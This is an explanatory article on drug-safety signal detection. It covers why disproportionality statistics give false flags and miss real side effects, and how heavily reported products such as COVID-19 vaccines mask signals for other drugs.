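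The share of true side effects that a rule flags also depends on which side effects are in the reference set. EMA's rule flagged only 11.2% of those in the set that Candore and colleagues used. But 81% of the side effects in that set had never been spontaneously reported for the drug concerned, and no statistic can flag a drug and side effect that have never been reported together. The rule flagged about 59% of the side effects that had at least one report.

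Timing creates another bias. Suppose a drug has four reports of pancreatitis when regulators add a warning, and doctors who have read the warning send in another 200. A method tested on all 204 reports would get credit for finding this side effect, even though it might have missed it when only four reports existed.

*Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) records when each side effect entered the EU product information. The team collected 17,763 versions of this information for centrally authorised medicines, going back to 1995, and used the language model DeepSeek V3 to extract the side effects. The reference set contains 110,823 drug-event pairs for medicines still on the market. With these dates, researchers can discard all reports that arrived after a side effect was listed and test whether a method would have flagged it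 earlier.

Only 28,289 of the pairs (25.5%) are useful for this, because the others were already in the product information when the medicine was approved. That is still far more than the 165 true pairs in the set used for VigiBase. Kefala and colleagues checked the extracted terms for every product by hand and found that they were 95.1% accurate and that omissions were the most common error.

The dates mark the approval of a new warning, which can come months after regulators first identified the problem. Reports prompted by the investigation may arrive in between, so a careful test would set its cut-off earlier. The set also contains only side effects, so researchers still have to decide which pairs to treat as false.

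Kefala and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that regulatory decisions make their list independent of the reports used to test methods. Most of EMA's potential signals come from screening EudraVigilance, so many warnings exist because a statistic flagged the drug and side effect as a pair. Side effects that the current method cannot detect are less likely to be investigated, and so less likely to be on the list. This gives methods that resemble the current one an advantage, whatever dates the test uses.

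### Where false flags come from

**Confounding by indication** occurs when the disease that a drug treats also causes the event. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin in VigiBase, compared with 114 expected. People take insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that listed diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 such reports, compared with 166 expected. Reports that did not mention diabetes still showed a slight excess, probably because many of those patients had unrecorded diabetes.

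Miscoding can make the disease a drug treats look like a side effect. Lanadelumab prevents attacks of hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder. VigiBase has 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema with lanadelumab, against 0.6 expected. A drug can't cause an inherited disease, though it might worsen one. Many of these reports probably recorded the reason for treatment as an event, or came from patient support programmes that report anything that happens to a participant. The ratio of observed to expected reports is close to 3,000, so a worklist sorted by that ratio alone would put this pair near the top.

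Language can cause coding errors too. Fusaroli and colleagues mention Italian reporters who confuse "delirium" with "delusion" because of the similar Italian spelling.

Publicity changes what people report. By the end of 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999 it received 42, when 0.4 were expected, after a fraudulent and since-retracted paper claimed that the vaccine caused autism. Reports of autism with other vaccines also became disproportionate, although those vaccines do not cause it either.

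**Litigation** can generate hundreds of nearly identical reports. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, compared with 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% list the same seven events, including hair loss, anxiety and emotional distress. Only six other reports in the database list all seven. Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports probably came from a single court case. When they removed every report with all seven events, 67 reports of anhedonia with docetaxel remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

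**Duplicate reports** can bring a drug-event pair up to the minimum number of reports. If five companies submit the same published case and the agency fails to link the reports, one patient is enough to meet EMA's usual minimum of five cases.

**Repeated testing** gives an unrelated pair more chances to be flagged. Khouri and colleagues analysed their 399 pairs in seven ways, such as using only reports from the United States, only serious reports, or only reports from health professionals. The standard analysis flagged 7.3% of the false pairs, but about 47% were flagged by at least one of the seven. The worst analysis, which also counted drugs that patients were taking but nobody suspected, flagged 37.6% of the false pairs by itself.

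A researcher who tried all seven analyses and published only the most striking result could therefore make nearly half of the false pairs look suspicious. Khouri and colleagues recommend registering the analysis in advance and publishing the results of several versions. Publishing several versions also helps distinguish true pairs from false ones, because true pairs were typically flagged by five of the seven analyses and false pairs by none. Agreement among these analyses is stronger evidence than agreement among the PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM, because the seven used different reports or comparison groups. But they still share many reports, and a publicity campaign could affect most of them.

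Routine screening repeats tests too, because agencies recalculate the statistics every month or quarter. Successive results are correlated because most of the reports stay the same, but an unrelated drug and event whose score stays near the threshold may eventually cross it.

### The case for and against correcting for multiple tests

If none of 100,000 pairs were real, a rule with a 2.5% false-positive rate would still flag 2,500 of them. Statisticians have two main ways to deal with this. The Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false discovery. To keep that chance below 5% in 100,000 tests, it flags only pairs with a *p*-value (the probability of an excess at least this large arising by chance) below 0.05/100,000, or 0.0000005. The earlier pair with 12 reports against 1.2 expected would pass easily, but one with three reports against 0.5 expected would fail, with a *p*-value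 of about 0.014.

Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings that a method accepts. In the usual version, a computer sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

*p*-value ≤ 0.05 × (position in the list) / (number of tests)

It accepts that pair and every pair ranked above it. With 100,000 tests, the thousandth pair needs a *p*-value of 0.0005 or less, which is 1,000 times Bonferroni's limit.

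Controlling the false-discovery rate suits screening because an agency can tolerate some false flags but needs to know roughly how many to expect. The IC's shrinkage and interval remove many chance findings but, as Fusaroli and colleagues point out, do not formally control this rate. Researchers who study birth defects after medicine use in pregnancy already use corrections that do. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases* recommends a "double" version, which takes account of groups of related medicines, because it is simple and performs better than the ordinary one. The paper describes the expert review that follows as the most important step.

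The main argument against correction is that it addresses only false flags that arise by chance. Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015), in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, tested correction on reports about 29 diabetes drugs and nine serious events, including heart attack and pancreatitis. They used a version designed for tests that look only for an excess of reports, because the standard method can be too cautious with such tests. Across FAERS and EudraVigilance, 311 drug-event combinations had at least one report. The PRR flagged 106 of these, and the correction removed one of those flags.

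The flags that remained after the correction for chance included heart attack and heart failure with metformin, in both databases, although metformin has an acceptable record on heart safety. Scotti and colleagues suggest that confounding may explain these flags. People with diabetes have more heart disease, and a correction for chance cannot remove an excess caused by the disease rather than the drug.

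Their test used events that were already under suspicion, and some pairs had thousands of reports, so few flags were likely to be due to chance and the method had unusually little room to improve the results. A correction would probably remove many more flags in a full database, where most pairs have only a handful of reports. It would also remove flags for some real side effects with few reports, which are often the ones an agency most wants to find early.

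The correction for multiple tests also depends on accurate *p*-values. *Statistical methods for exploring spontaneous adverse event reporting databases* tested simulated data for differences between men and women where none existed. Even after correction, the PRR and ROR produced false findings much more often than the intended 5%. A likelihood-ratio test stayed close to its target.

An agency could reasonably use false-discovery control to decide how far down a list of small counts to go. It should not tell reviewers that only 5% of the remaining flags are false, because the 5% doesn't include false flags caused by confounding, miscoding or any other bias.

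### Weighing a wasted review against a missed harm

Low precision may be acceptable if reviews take little effort and missed harms are serious. At 9% precision, reviewers check about 11 flags for each real side effect they find, which is worthwhile if finding one is worth more than the effort of 11 reviews.

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes a test of the PRR on past reports. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 405 important side effects were added to the product information of 191 products. The PRR would have flagged 217 of them (53.6%) an average of 2.45 years before regulators raised them by other means. It flagged 79 later than the regulators did and never flagged the other 109.

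Over the same period, the PRR produced 1,561 flags that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for each side effect found early. Even if each evaluation took a week, about seven weeks of work would give almost two and a half years of extra warning about an important harm. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a reviewer who saw three poor reports in 2004 might have closed the case, and the early flag would then have given no extra warning.

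The choice of threshold also depends on what the additional flags would add. In a test of the PRR on EudraVigilance, raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 25% of the false flags but also lost 12% of the real side effects that the lower minimum had detected early. That loss may be acceptable for a mild rash with an old drug, but not for liver failure with a new one.

For the four prostate and diabetes drugs, the same increase in the threshold from three reports to five removed between 33% and 70% of the unclassified flags that experts considered worth reviewing. Nobody knows how many of the removed flags were real. Kurz reports that PROTECT advises agencies to set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of signals and the staff available to review them.

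False flags can also cause reviewers to miss real ones. Fusaroli and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms stop taking them seriously. If reviewers become careless after dismissing 20 flags in a row, lowering the threshold could lead them to recognise fewer real side effects, even though they are shown more.

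## Why real side effects go unflagged

Many real side effects never reach reviewers. When EMA tested the PRR on past reports, it found that regulators had learned of nearly half of the important side effects by other means before the statistic flagged them, if it flagged them at all. A side effect can be missed at any point between the patient and the worklist, often before anyone calculates a statistic.

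### Harms that nobody suspects

People file a spontaneous report when they suspect that a drug caused harm. Most people will suspect a drug if a strange rash appears the day after the first tablet. But if a woman falls on the stairs and breaks her hip after five years on a drug that weakens bones, she will probably blame the fall, not the drug.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (2022) describes a survey of 132 health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a side effect. Of those 55, 43 (78%) said they would have reported one if they had ever suspected it. Some may have said this to look good. But many of the 43 had probably seen a side effect without recognising it, since side effects cause 3.5% to 10% of hospital admissions, according to estimates cited in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon,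 Costa and colleagues, 2023).

When doctors don't suspect a drug of causing a side effect, they report it less often, which lowers the disproportionality ratio as well as the count. The earlier drug had 12 reports of liver failure against 1.2 expected. If doctors connected liver failure with this drug only a tenth as often as they do with other drugs, the database would hold about one report. The ratio would be close to 1, and no threshold would flag the pair.

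### Suspicions that nobody reports

Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), is still the standard source for how many side effects go unreported. It covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share left unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

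Serious side effects were reported only somewhat more often. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for serious or severe ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious ones. In nineteen studies of particular serious side effects of particular drugs, the median was 85%.

These figures are 20 years old, and patients in many countries can now report side effects online, but nobody seems to have replaced the figures. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and still cites an estimate from 2006.

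An agency also can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying every count by 17, because reporting rates vary too much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022) cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The right multiplier would be 25 for the Canadian count and 1.4 for the Australian one.

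García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals don't report. They sorted the reasons using an expanded version of a 1976 scheme known as Inman's "seven deadly sins". The most common were:

| Reason | What it means | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing how to report, or thinking that only serious or unexpected effects count | 56 | 38% |
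| Lethargy | No time, no interest, or putting it off | 55 | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 30 | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 22 | 34% |
| No form | Not having the reporting form to hand | 22 | 37% |

Diffidence and insecurity are especially unhelpful because agencies want reports from people who are unsure. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009. Training increases reporting, but the effect wears off. None of the 65 studies described the professionals who did not respond, so the surveys are weak evidence about them.

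If doctors under-report every drug and event equally, the ratios stay the same and only the counts fall. Lower counts still matter when a rule requires a minimum number of reports. Suppose a new drug causes ten cases of liver failure in its first year, and each has a 6% chance of leading to a report. The chance that the agency hears of none of them is 54%, and the chance that it receives at least three reports, the EU's minimum for closely watched medicines, is about 2%.

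### Reports split between names and codes

Even when side effects are reported, the reports can be split among different names for the same drug. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* (Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues, 2017) found that each active ingredient in FAERS has 16 names on average, and the antidepressant fluoxetine has 378. Under the brand name Prozac alone, there were four reports of sexual dysfunction, a well-known side effect, which was not significantly more than expected. Combining all the names gave 87 reports, 6.7 times the expected number.

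The painkiller indomethacin showed the same pattern. Stomach ulcers were 10.4 times as common as expected when its reports were combined, but at most 1.8 times as common under any single trade name. Agencies put a lot of work into preventing reports from being split this way, and in 2025 EMA recoded 84,358 medicine and substance terms. Researchers who download the raw American files have to recode the names themselves.

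Event codes are harder to combine because there is often no single correct grouping. If six reports of the same illness are split evenly among three preferred terms, each term has only two reports and misses a minimum of three. Pooling the terms brings the count to six, but it also pools every other drug's reports under those terms. If a drug causes only one of the three events, the pooled ratio can be lower than the ratio for that event alone.

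### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, went on sale in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. NEJM Clinician reports that Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because a trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it for over 18 months than among those on placebo.

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) put the excess in that trial at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. They multiply this rate by the number of users to suggest that the drug could have caused 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. That total is probably too high, since many users took the drug for much less time than the trial patients did.

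A drug can cause thousands of heart attacks a year that individual doctors don't notice. Suppose a doctor has 20 elderly patients on a drug, each of whom would have a 1% chance of a heart attack in a year without it. At that rate, the doctor would see one heart attack among them every five years on average. If the drug doubles the risk, the doctor sees one every two and a half years, in patients who might well have had one anyway. Across a million such patients, there would be 10,000 extra heart attacks a year.

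In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) used past VigiBase reports to work out when rofecoxib would have been flagged for heart attacks. By their count, the first report arrived in late 2003. The EB05 passed 2 in the last quarter of 2004, just after rofecoxib's withdrawal, and later reached 48. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk had become public.

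That result may overstate how badly disproportionality failed, because Patadia and colleagues counted only three preferred terms: "acute myocardial infarction", "silent myocardial infarction" and a term for signs on a heart trace. They left out "myocardial infarction", the ordinary term for a heart attack. Maciejewski and colleagues, who included it, found that heart attacks made up a large share of the FAERS reports on rofecoxib from 1999 onwards. Doctors filed most of the early reports, and lawyers filed substantially more after a clinical trial publicised the risk in November 2000.

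Other evidence from before the withdrawal is mixed. A 2001 analysis of the WHO's database by Zhao and colleagues found more heart attacks than expected with rofecoxib, though no more than with celecoxib, a similar painkiller. British reports showed no significant excess. In the French national database, serious arterial clots were reported disproportionately often for events up to the end of 2001, with an ROR of 4.2. But that figure is based on when the events happened, and some of the reports may have arrived years later, so regulators might not have seen the excess at the time.

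Even a flag would probably not have settled the matter, because better evidence was already available. In a trial submitted to the FDA in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, another painkiller. Merck's researchers argued that naproxen had protected the heart. According to HCPLive, a later analysis of pooled trial data found a 35% increase in cardiovascular events or deaths by June 2001 and a 43% increase by September 2004. The US label carried a warning from April 2002. The long delay was therefore due as much to how people interpreted the trials as to the limits of the reports.

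### Pairs that the rules leave out

Some harms produce enough reports but fall outside the filters. UMC's filter for new drugs excluded any drug that had been in VigiBase for more than five years. Co-trimoxazole, which doctors have prescribed for decades, could not have passed it, even though regulators added circulatory shock to its product information only in 2025.

Rules that flag only events on a list of serious ones also miss real side effects. During the period of EMA's test, regulators added 532 side effects to the product information of the 191 products, and 405 of these were on the list of important events. A rule restricted to that list would have missed the other 127 however many reports there were. Excluding them is a deliberate choice, and it may be a sensible one, since those effects are usually milder.

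Other harms do not fit into a drug-event pair. In 2025 the EU's safety committee examined whether tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, weakens the effect of warfarin, which prevents blood clots. It also found that the cancer drug enzalutamide can make a laboratory test overstate a patient's blood level of the heart drug digoxin. Each case involves two medicines, so a table that counts one medicine at a time may show nothing unusual. EMA says its working group on signal methods has renewed its focus on interactions.

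A drug-event pair that meets every condition can still go unflagged if so many reports of the event involve another product that they raise the expected count.

### How often statistics gave the earlier warning

The EMA test, which Alvarez and colleagues published in 2010, gives an idea of the combined size of these losses. For each side effect, the researchers compared the date when regulators first raised it by their usual methods with the date when the drug and side effect pair first had at least three reports and a lower PRR limit above 1. About 54% of the important side effects met these statistical criteria before regulators raised them.

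That left 188 that the statistic flagged late or had not flagged by the end of the study period, though some of the unflagged ones may have passed the threshold afterwards. The researchers found a clear explanation for 111 of the 188 but not for the other 77, which make up 19% of all the important side effects in the test. An agency can address some of the explained failures by improving its coding or lowering a minimum count, but the unexplained ones are hard to fix.

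The average lead of 2.45 years covers only the side effects that the statistic flagged first. Screening brought no warning forward for nearly half the side effects, so its average benefit across all of them is smaller. The test also covered only medicines with a single approval for the whole EU (Applied Clinical Trials, *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier*, 2010). Old generic medicines might give different results.

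Alvarez and colleagues concluded that agencies should use statistics to supplement their established methods. An agency that relied on the PRR alone would still have lacked a flag for more than a quarter of the important side effects when the study ended.

### Detection without a flag

The oldest alternative is for a doctor to notice something strange, as McBride did with thalidomide. A single striking case can be enough to raise a signal. Many signals still begin with a clinician who decides an event is worth reporting, according to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (2026).

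Doctors also publish such cases, and agencies read the journals. The literature supplied 22% of the potential signals that EMA's staff reviewed in 2024 (about 276) and 27% in 2025 (about 324). Over the same period, the number from database screening fell from about 953 to about 817, and the share from other regulators, including those of the United States, Japan and Canada, rose from 1% to 4%. EMA does not break down its results by source, so outsiders cannot tell whether a journal article is a better lead than a database flag.

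These routes overlap. EMA's literature service has turned published articles into more than 58,000 cases in EudraVigilance since 2015, so a case that a reader first notices in an article may later help produce a flag. Of the 60 signals the safety committee assessed in 2025, about 85% drew on EudraVigilance data, and the other nine or so relied entirely on other evidence.

Trials that continue after approval are another source. They were decisive for rofecoxib, but they are slow and expensive.

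Health records don't depend on anyone suspecting a drug. A hospital records a heart attack and a pharmacy records a prescription whether or not anyone connects the two. Researchers can also count the people who took the drug without harm. The FDA created its Sentinel System in 2008 to monitor drug safety with such records, and by 2016 the system held insurance data on 178 million people.

Researchers have tested the idea several times on rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues used seven European databases covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the rate of heart attacks was 4.5 times as high when patients were taking rofecoxib as when they were not. But the method did not correct for confounding, and people who need arthritis drugs tend to be older and less healthy. The ratio later settled at about 2. Patadia and colleagues also note that getting access to the data could have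 taken six months to a year.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues analyzed British general-practice records from 1999 to 2004 using two study designs. The first compared 3,218 patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not. Current users of rofecoxib had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the difference first became statistically significant with three years of data.

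The second design compared each patient's drug use just before a heart attack with the same patient's use several months earlier. If rofecoxib triggers heart attacks, patients should be more likely to have taken it just before the event. In the data, 42% had taken it in the three months before, against 29% in earlier periods. This design removes the effect of fixed differences between patients, such as sex or genes, and it gave a significant result after only two years. However, it exaggerates the risk when more and more people are starting a drug, as they were in those years. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which the association appeared after 1.5 years with one design and 3.5 years with another.

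Hospital admissions alone might have hinted at rofecoxib's heart risk. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007) found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were 18.5% higher while both rofecoxib and celecoxib were on sale, and that an unusual rise disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. Many other things can change admissions at two hospitals, so this would have been weak evidence against any particular drug.

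All of these studies began with a known harm. Finding an unknown one means searching across thousands of drugs and events, which again raises the problem of false flags. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 101 studies of signal detection in health records and found that only four had screened every drug and outcome in a database. In the studies that compared several methods, the average chance of ranking a real side effect above an unrelated drug-event pair ranged from about 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 81%.

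Health records are also poor at finding the rare harms that spontaneous reports find best. In 2000, the seven European databases contained about 5,560 patient-years of rofecoxib use. That was enough for 49 heart attacks, but a side effect that strikes one user in 10,000 each year would probably not have occurred at all. Records and reports therefore work well together. In Europe, combining them is still partly a plan. EMA's working group has made health-record data a priority for future work on signals, and its members suggest using DARWIN EU, the agency's network of health databases, to gather evidence while regulators are still validating a signal.

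### Why nobody can count the misses

An agency can estimate how many of its flags are false by reviewing them, but it has no list of the real side effects it failed to flag. Checking every unflagged pair would take far more work than screening was meant to save, and many missed harms have no reports to check.

Researchers therefore start from harms that someone eventually found by other means. The 405 side effects in the EMA test all reached the product information, so the 54% measures how often the PRR gave early warning of harms that regulators eventually discovered. It excludes every harm that both missed. Even the estimates of under-reporting have this problem, because the intensive searches they rely on must have overlooked some side effects. Coste and colleagues found that the lack of an agreed reference set made studies of health records hard to compare.

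Comparing the results of two detection methods can give a rough estimate of how many side effects both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose statistical analysis finds 60 real side effects and health records show 50, with 30 in both groups. The statistical analysis has then found 30 of the 50 in the records, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all real side effects, there are 100 in total. Together the two methods found 80, so both missed 20.

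The calculation assumes that the methods miss different things. If both tend to miss the same harms, such as those that appear only after many years, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Drug-safety methods often do miss the same harms, because doctors' suspicions influence the reports, the journal articles and the decision to start a health-record study.

We know that rofecoxib's heart risk was detected late partly because Merck compared the drug with placebo for long enough to reveal it, in a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps. If another drug raises the risk of heart attacks by a fifth but never goes through such a trial, that effect may not appear on any list of missed side effects.

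## How heavily reported products hide signals for others

Disproportionality statistics may fail to flag a side effect that doctors have reported accurately, because they compare each product with the rest of the database. If one product supplies most of the reports of an event, it raises the expected count of that event for every other product. Researchers call this masking, or competition bias. Evans and colleagues described it in 2001, in the paper that introduced the PRR.

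### How product M hides product A's side effect

In a hypothetical database of 1,000,000 reports, 2,000 mention a particular event. Of those, 1,800 name product M, a well-known cause of the event, and eight name product A. No report names both products.

| | Reports of the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 8 | 4,000 | 0.20% |
| Product M | 1,800 | 50,000 | 3.60% |
| All other products | 192 | 946,000 | 0.02% |
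| Total | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.20% |

The event is ten times as common in A's reports as in those for the other products. The PRR does not show this, because it pools M with everything else:

PRR with M's reports = (8 / 4,000) / (1,992 / 996,000) = 1.00

PRR without M's reports = (8 / 4,000) / (192 / 946,000) ≈ 9.9

Removing M's reports moves A's 95% interval from 0.5–2.0 to 4.9–20.0, although A's own reports do not change. Shrinkage does not correct this, because the IC and the EBGM use the same inflated expected count. A's IC is 0 with M's reports and 2.7 without them.

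M has only 5% of the reports in the database. It masks A because it has 90% of the reports of this event.

Masking may delay a flag instead of preventing it. With M's reports in the comparison, 14 of A's 4,000 reports would have to mention the event before the pair passed EMA's usual rule, compared with five if M's reports were excluded.

### The masking ratio

Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *A conceptual approach to the masking effect of measures of disproportionality*, proposed a masking ratio to measure the effect. It divides the value of a statistic without the masking product's reports by its value with them. For the observed-to-expected ratio, this simplifies to

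masking ratio = (1 − M's share of all reports) / (1 − M's share of the event's reports)

In the example, that is (1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.90) = 9.5. For the PRR, it is 9.9, because the PRR excludes A's reports from the comparison.

The formula includes nothing specific to A, so M reduces every other product's observed-to-expected ratio for this event by the same factor, as long as no report names both M and that product. The next table shows how that factor depends on M's share of the event's reports, if M still accounts for 5% of all reports in the database.

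| M's share of the event's reports | Masking ratio |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 1.90 |
| 75% | 3.80 |
| 90% | 9.50 |

The masking ratio rises slowly at first and then steeply as one product's share of an event's reports grows. Removing a product that supplies half of the reports can at most double the other products' reporting ratios. Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, call masking important when the masking ratio is above 3, which requires one product to supply more than two-thirds of the event's reports.

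A masking ratio below 1 means that M makes other products look worse. For example, if M has 5% of all reports but only 1% of the reports of some other event, it lowers the expected count of that event for other products. Removing M would raise that count and weaken their flags.

Two products can also jointly mask a third. Suppose each supplies 45% of an event's reports and has few reports of anything else. Removing one would raise the other products' ratios by a factor of about 1.8, but removing both would raise them tenfold. Checking one product at a time can therefore miss most of the masking.

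Many agencies look at the lower limit of the PRR's confidence interval, so Maignen and colleagues also worked out a masking ratio for that limit. The product that masks the PRR most also masks its lower limit most. But when analysts remove that product, the lower limit usually rises less than the PRR, because a smaller comparison group widens the interval. In one of their examples, an event has 20 reports, of which 16 name the masking product and three name the product under study. Removing the masking product multiplies the PRR by 17 but its lower limit by only 6.

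### Why slight masking is common and important masking is rare

In 2014 the same team also measured masking across nearly 50,000 drug-event pairs in EudraVigilance and the drug company Pfizer's database. Other products masked about 60% of the pairs in EudraVigilance and 84% of those in Pfizer's database to some degree. Important masking affected only 0.003% of pairs. Yet removing the strongest masking product produced 974 new flags in EudraVigilance, including some for real side effects.

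The 60% includes every pair with a masking ratio even slightly above 1, so it is consistent with the 0.003%, which is only one or two pairs out of 50,000. For almost any event, some product has a disproportionately large share of the reports, which is enough to mask the others slightly.

Slight masking can still keep a pair from being flagged if its PRR is just below the threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a masking ratio of 1.04, a PRR of 1.95 would rise to 2.03 after the removal, and the pair would be flagged. Nearly all of the 974 new flags must have come from small changes like this.

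One of them concerned fusafungine, a throat and nose spray. Maignen and colleagues report that its masking ratio was only 1.04, and that the flag appeared in their analysis five years before the EU withdrew approval for such sprays because of the risk. This is a success, but it is weak evidence for unmasking in particular, because if the threshold was 2, lowering it to 1.92 would have flagged the same pair.

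The team also found that removing the masking products hardly changed the ranking of pairs, as expected from the formula when most ratios are close to 1. Products reported with the same event also keep roughly the same order, because removal multiplies their ratios by about the same amount. Masking therefore matters less to an agency that works down a ranked list than to one that uses a fixed cut-off, except in the rare extreme cases.

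Most of the affected events had fewer than 100 reports in the database. One product can supply most of 50 reports much more easily than most of 50,000. Unfortunately, spontaneous reports are also most useful for rare events. Masking also affected events that people reported unusually often because of publicity.

The products that mask signals most strongly are usually known causes of the event. Drugs that prevent blood clots, for example, account for many reports of bleeding. *Risk of Bleeding Associated With Antidepressants* cites a study by Pariente and colleagues in which removing these drugs from the data revealed flags for stomach and gullet bleeding with prednisone, the dementia drug rivastigmine and the acne drug isotretinoin. The same removal made little difference for antidepressants, adding flags only for bleeding with duloxetine and venlafaxine.

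### What COVID-19 vaccine reports did to the databases

The largest test of masking came after the early studies, with the COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021, 49.2% of the reports that VigiBase received concerned only these vaccines (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023, *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*). Many of these reports described common reactions to vaccination, such as fever and headache.

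The team calculated flags with and without the vaccine reports, using data from VigiBase, FAERS and Japan's database. For the 25 events whose reporting had risen most, including the vaccine reports reduced the number of flags by 32.4% on average. For headache, 387 drugs had a flag without them and only 221 with them. The average masking ratio for headache was just 1.3, so slight masking can remove a large share of the flags when many pairs are near the threshold.

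VigiBase lost 40% of its flags for the 25 events, while FAERS lost none. Americans report vaccine side effects to a separate system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), so those reports do not enter the comparison group for drugs. The FDA's new platform, AEMS, combines the two sets of reports. If analysts calculated statistics across the combined set, vaccine reports could start to mask signals for drugs there too.

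Across all 919 events in the study, the vaccine reports did not reduce the number of flags. For the typical event, flags rose by 11.3% from before the pandemic when the vaccine reports were included and by 7.7% when they were excluded. Most of these events are uncommon after vaccination, so the extra reports lowered the counts expected for other products, which were then flagged slightly more often.

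The same thing happened when researchers recalculated the ROR for 52 signals in EudraVigilance, involving 38 active substances. Removing COVID-19 vaccine reports lowered the ROR's lower limit for 35 signals, raised it for 15 and left two unchanged. In six cases the lower limit crossed 1:

| Medicine and event | Lower limit with vaccine reports | Lower limit without them |
|---|---|---|
| Caplacizumab and heavy menstrual bleeding | 0.98 | 3.47 |
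| Vortioxetine and heavy menstrual bleeding | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Azacitidine and pericarditis | 0.81 | 2.01 |
| Ziprasidone and absence of periods | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| Bleomycin and immune thrombocytopenia (a low platelet count) | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Adalimumab and immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome | 1.14 | 0.94 |

The vaccines had masked the first five pairs. Four of these involve menstrual problems or pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), which people often reported after COVID-19 vaccination. The lower limit rose by the same factor, 3.5, for caplacizumab and vortioxetine, as expected if masking depends on the event and hardly at all on the drug whose signal is hidden.

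The researchers go too far in calling the adalimumab flag a false positive, because the flag's dependence on the vaccine reports does not show that the drug is harmless. The five masked pairs out of 52 also do not show how common masking is, because the 52 were not a random sample. They were signals that the EU's safety committee had discussed or that the researchers had picked out of EudraVigilance.

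EMA's working group on signal methods has since completed its own "impact assessment for COVID-19 masking effect" under its plan for 2022 to 2025. EMA's annual report lists the project but gives no results, and EMA does not seem to have published the assessment separately.

In VAERS, vaccines masked one another. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a rare side effect of smallpox vaccines and of the COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna. In May 2021, the PRR for myocarditis with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was 1.44, and removing reports about smallpox vaccines raised it to 2.48. By October, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had become the strongest masking product. Removing reports about it raised Moderna's PRR from 1.2 to 4.98, and also removing those about smallpox vaccines raised it to 8.14. Regulators had already recognised the risk by other means. Because masking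 products can change within months, an agency cannot identify them once and reuse the list.

### What removing a product's reports costs

The simplest remedy, used in these studies, is to leave out the masking product's reports and recalculate the statistic. Montes-Grajales and colleagues recommend doing this for COVID-19 vaccines in VigiBase and the Japanese database. When they did so, the number of flags for the 25 most affected events returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level.

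Removing product M's reports reveals A's real side effect, but it also produces false flags. In this example, a harmless product with 5,000 reports would get about one report of the event by chance, and it has about a 2% chance of getting four or more. Four reports would be enough to pass the older PRR rule once M's reports were removed. With M's reports included, the expected count is ten, so four reports would not produce a flag.

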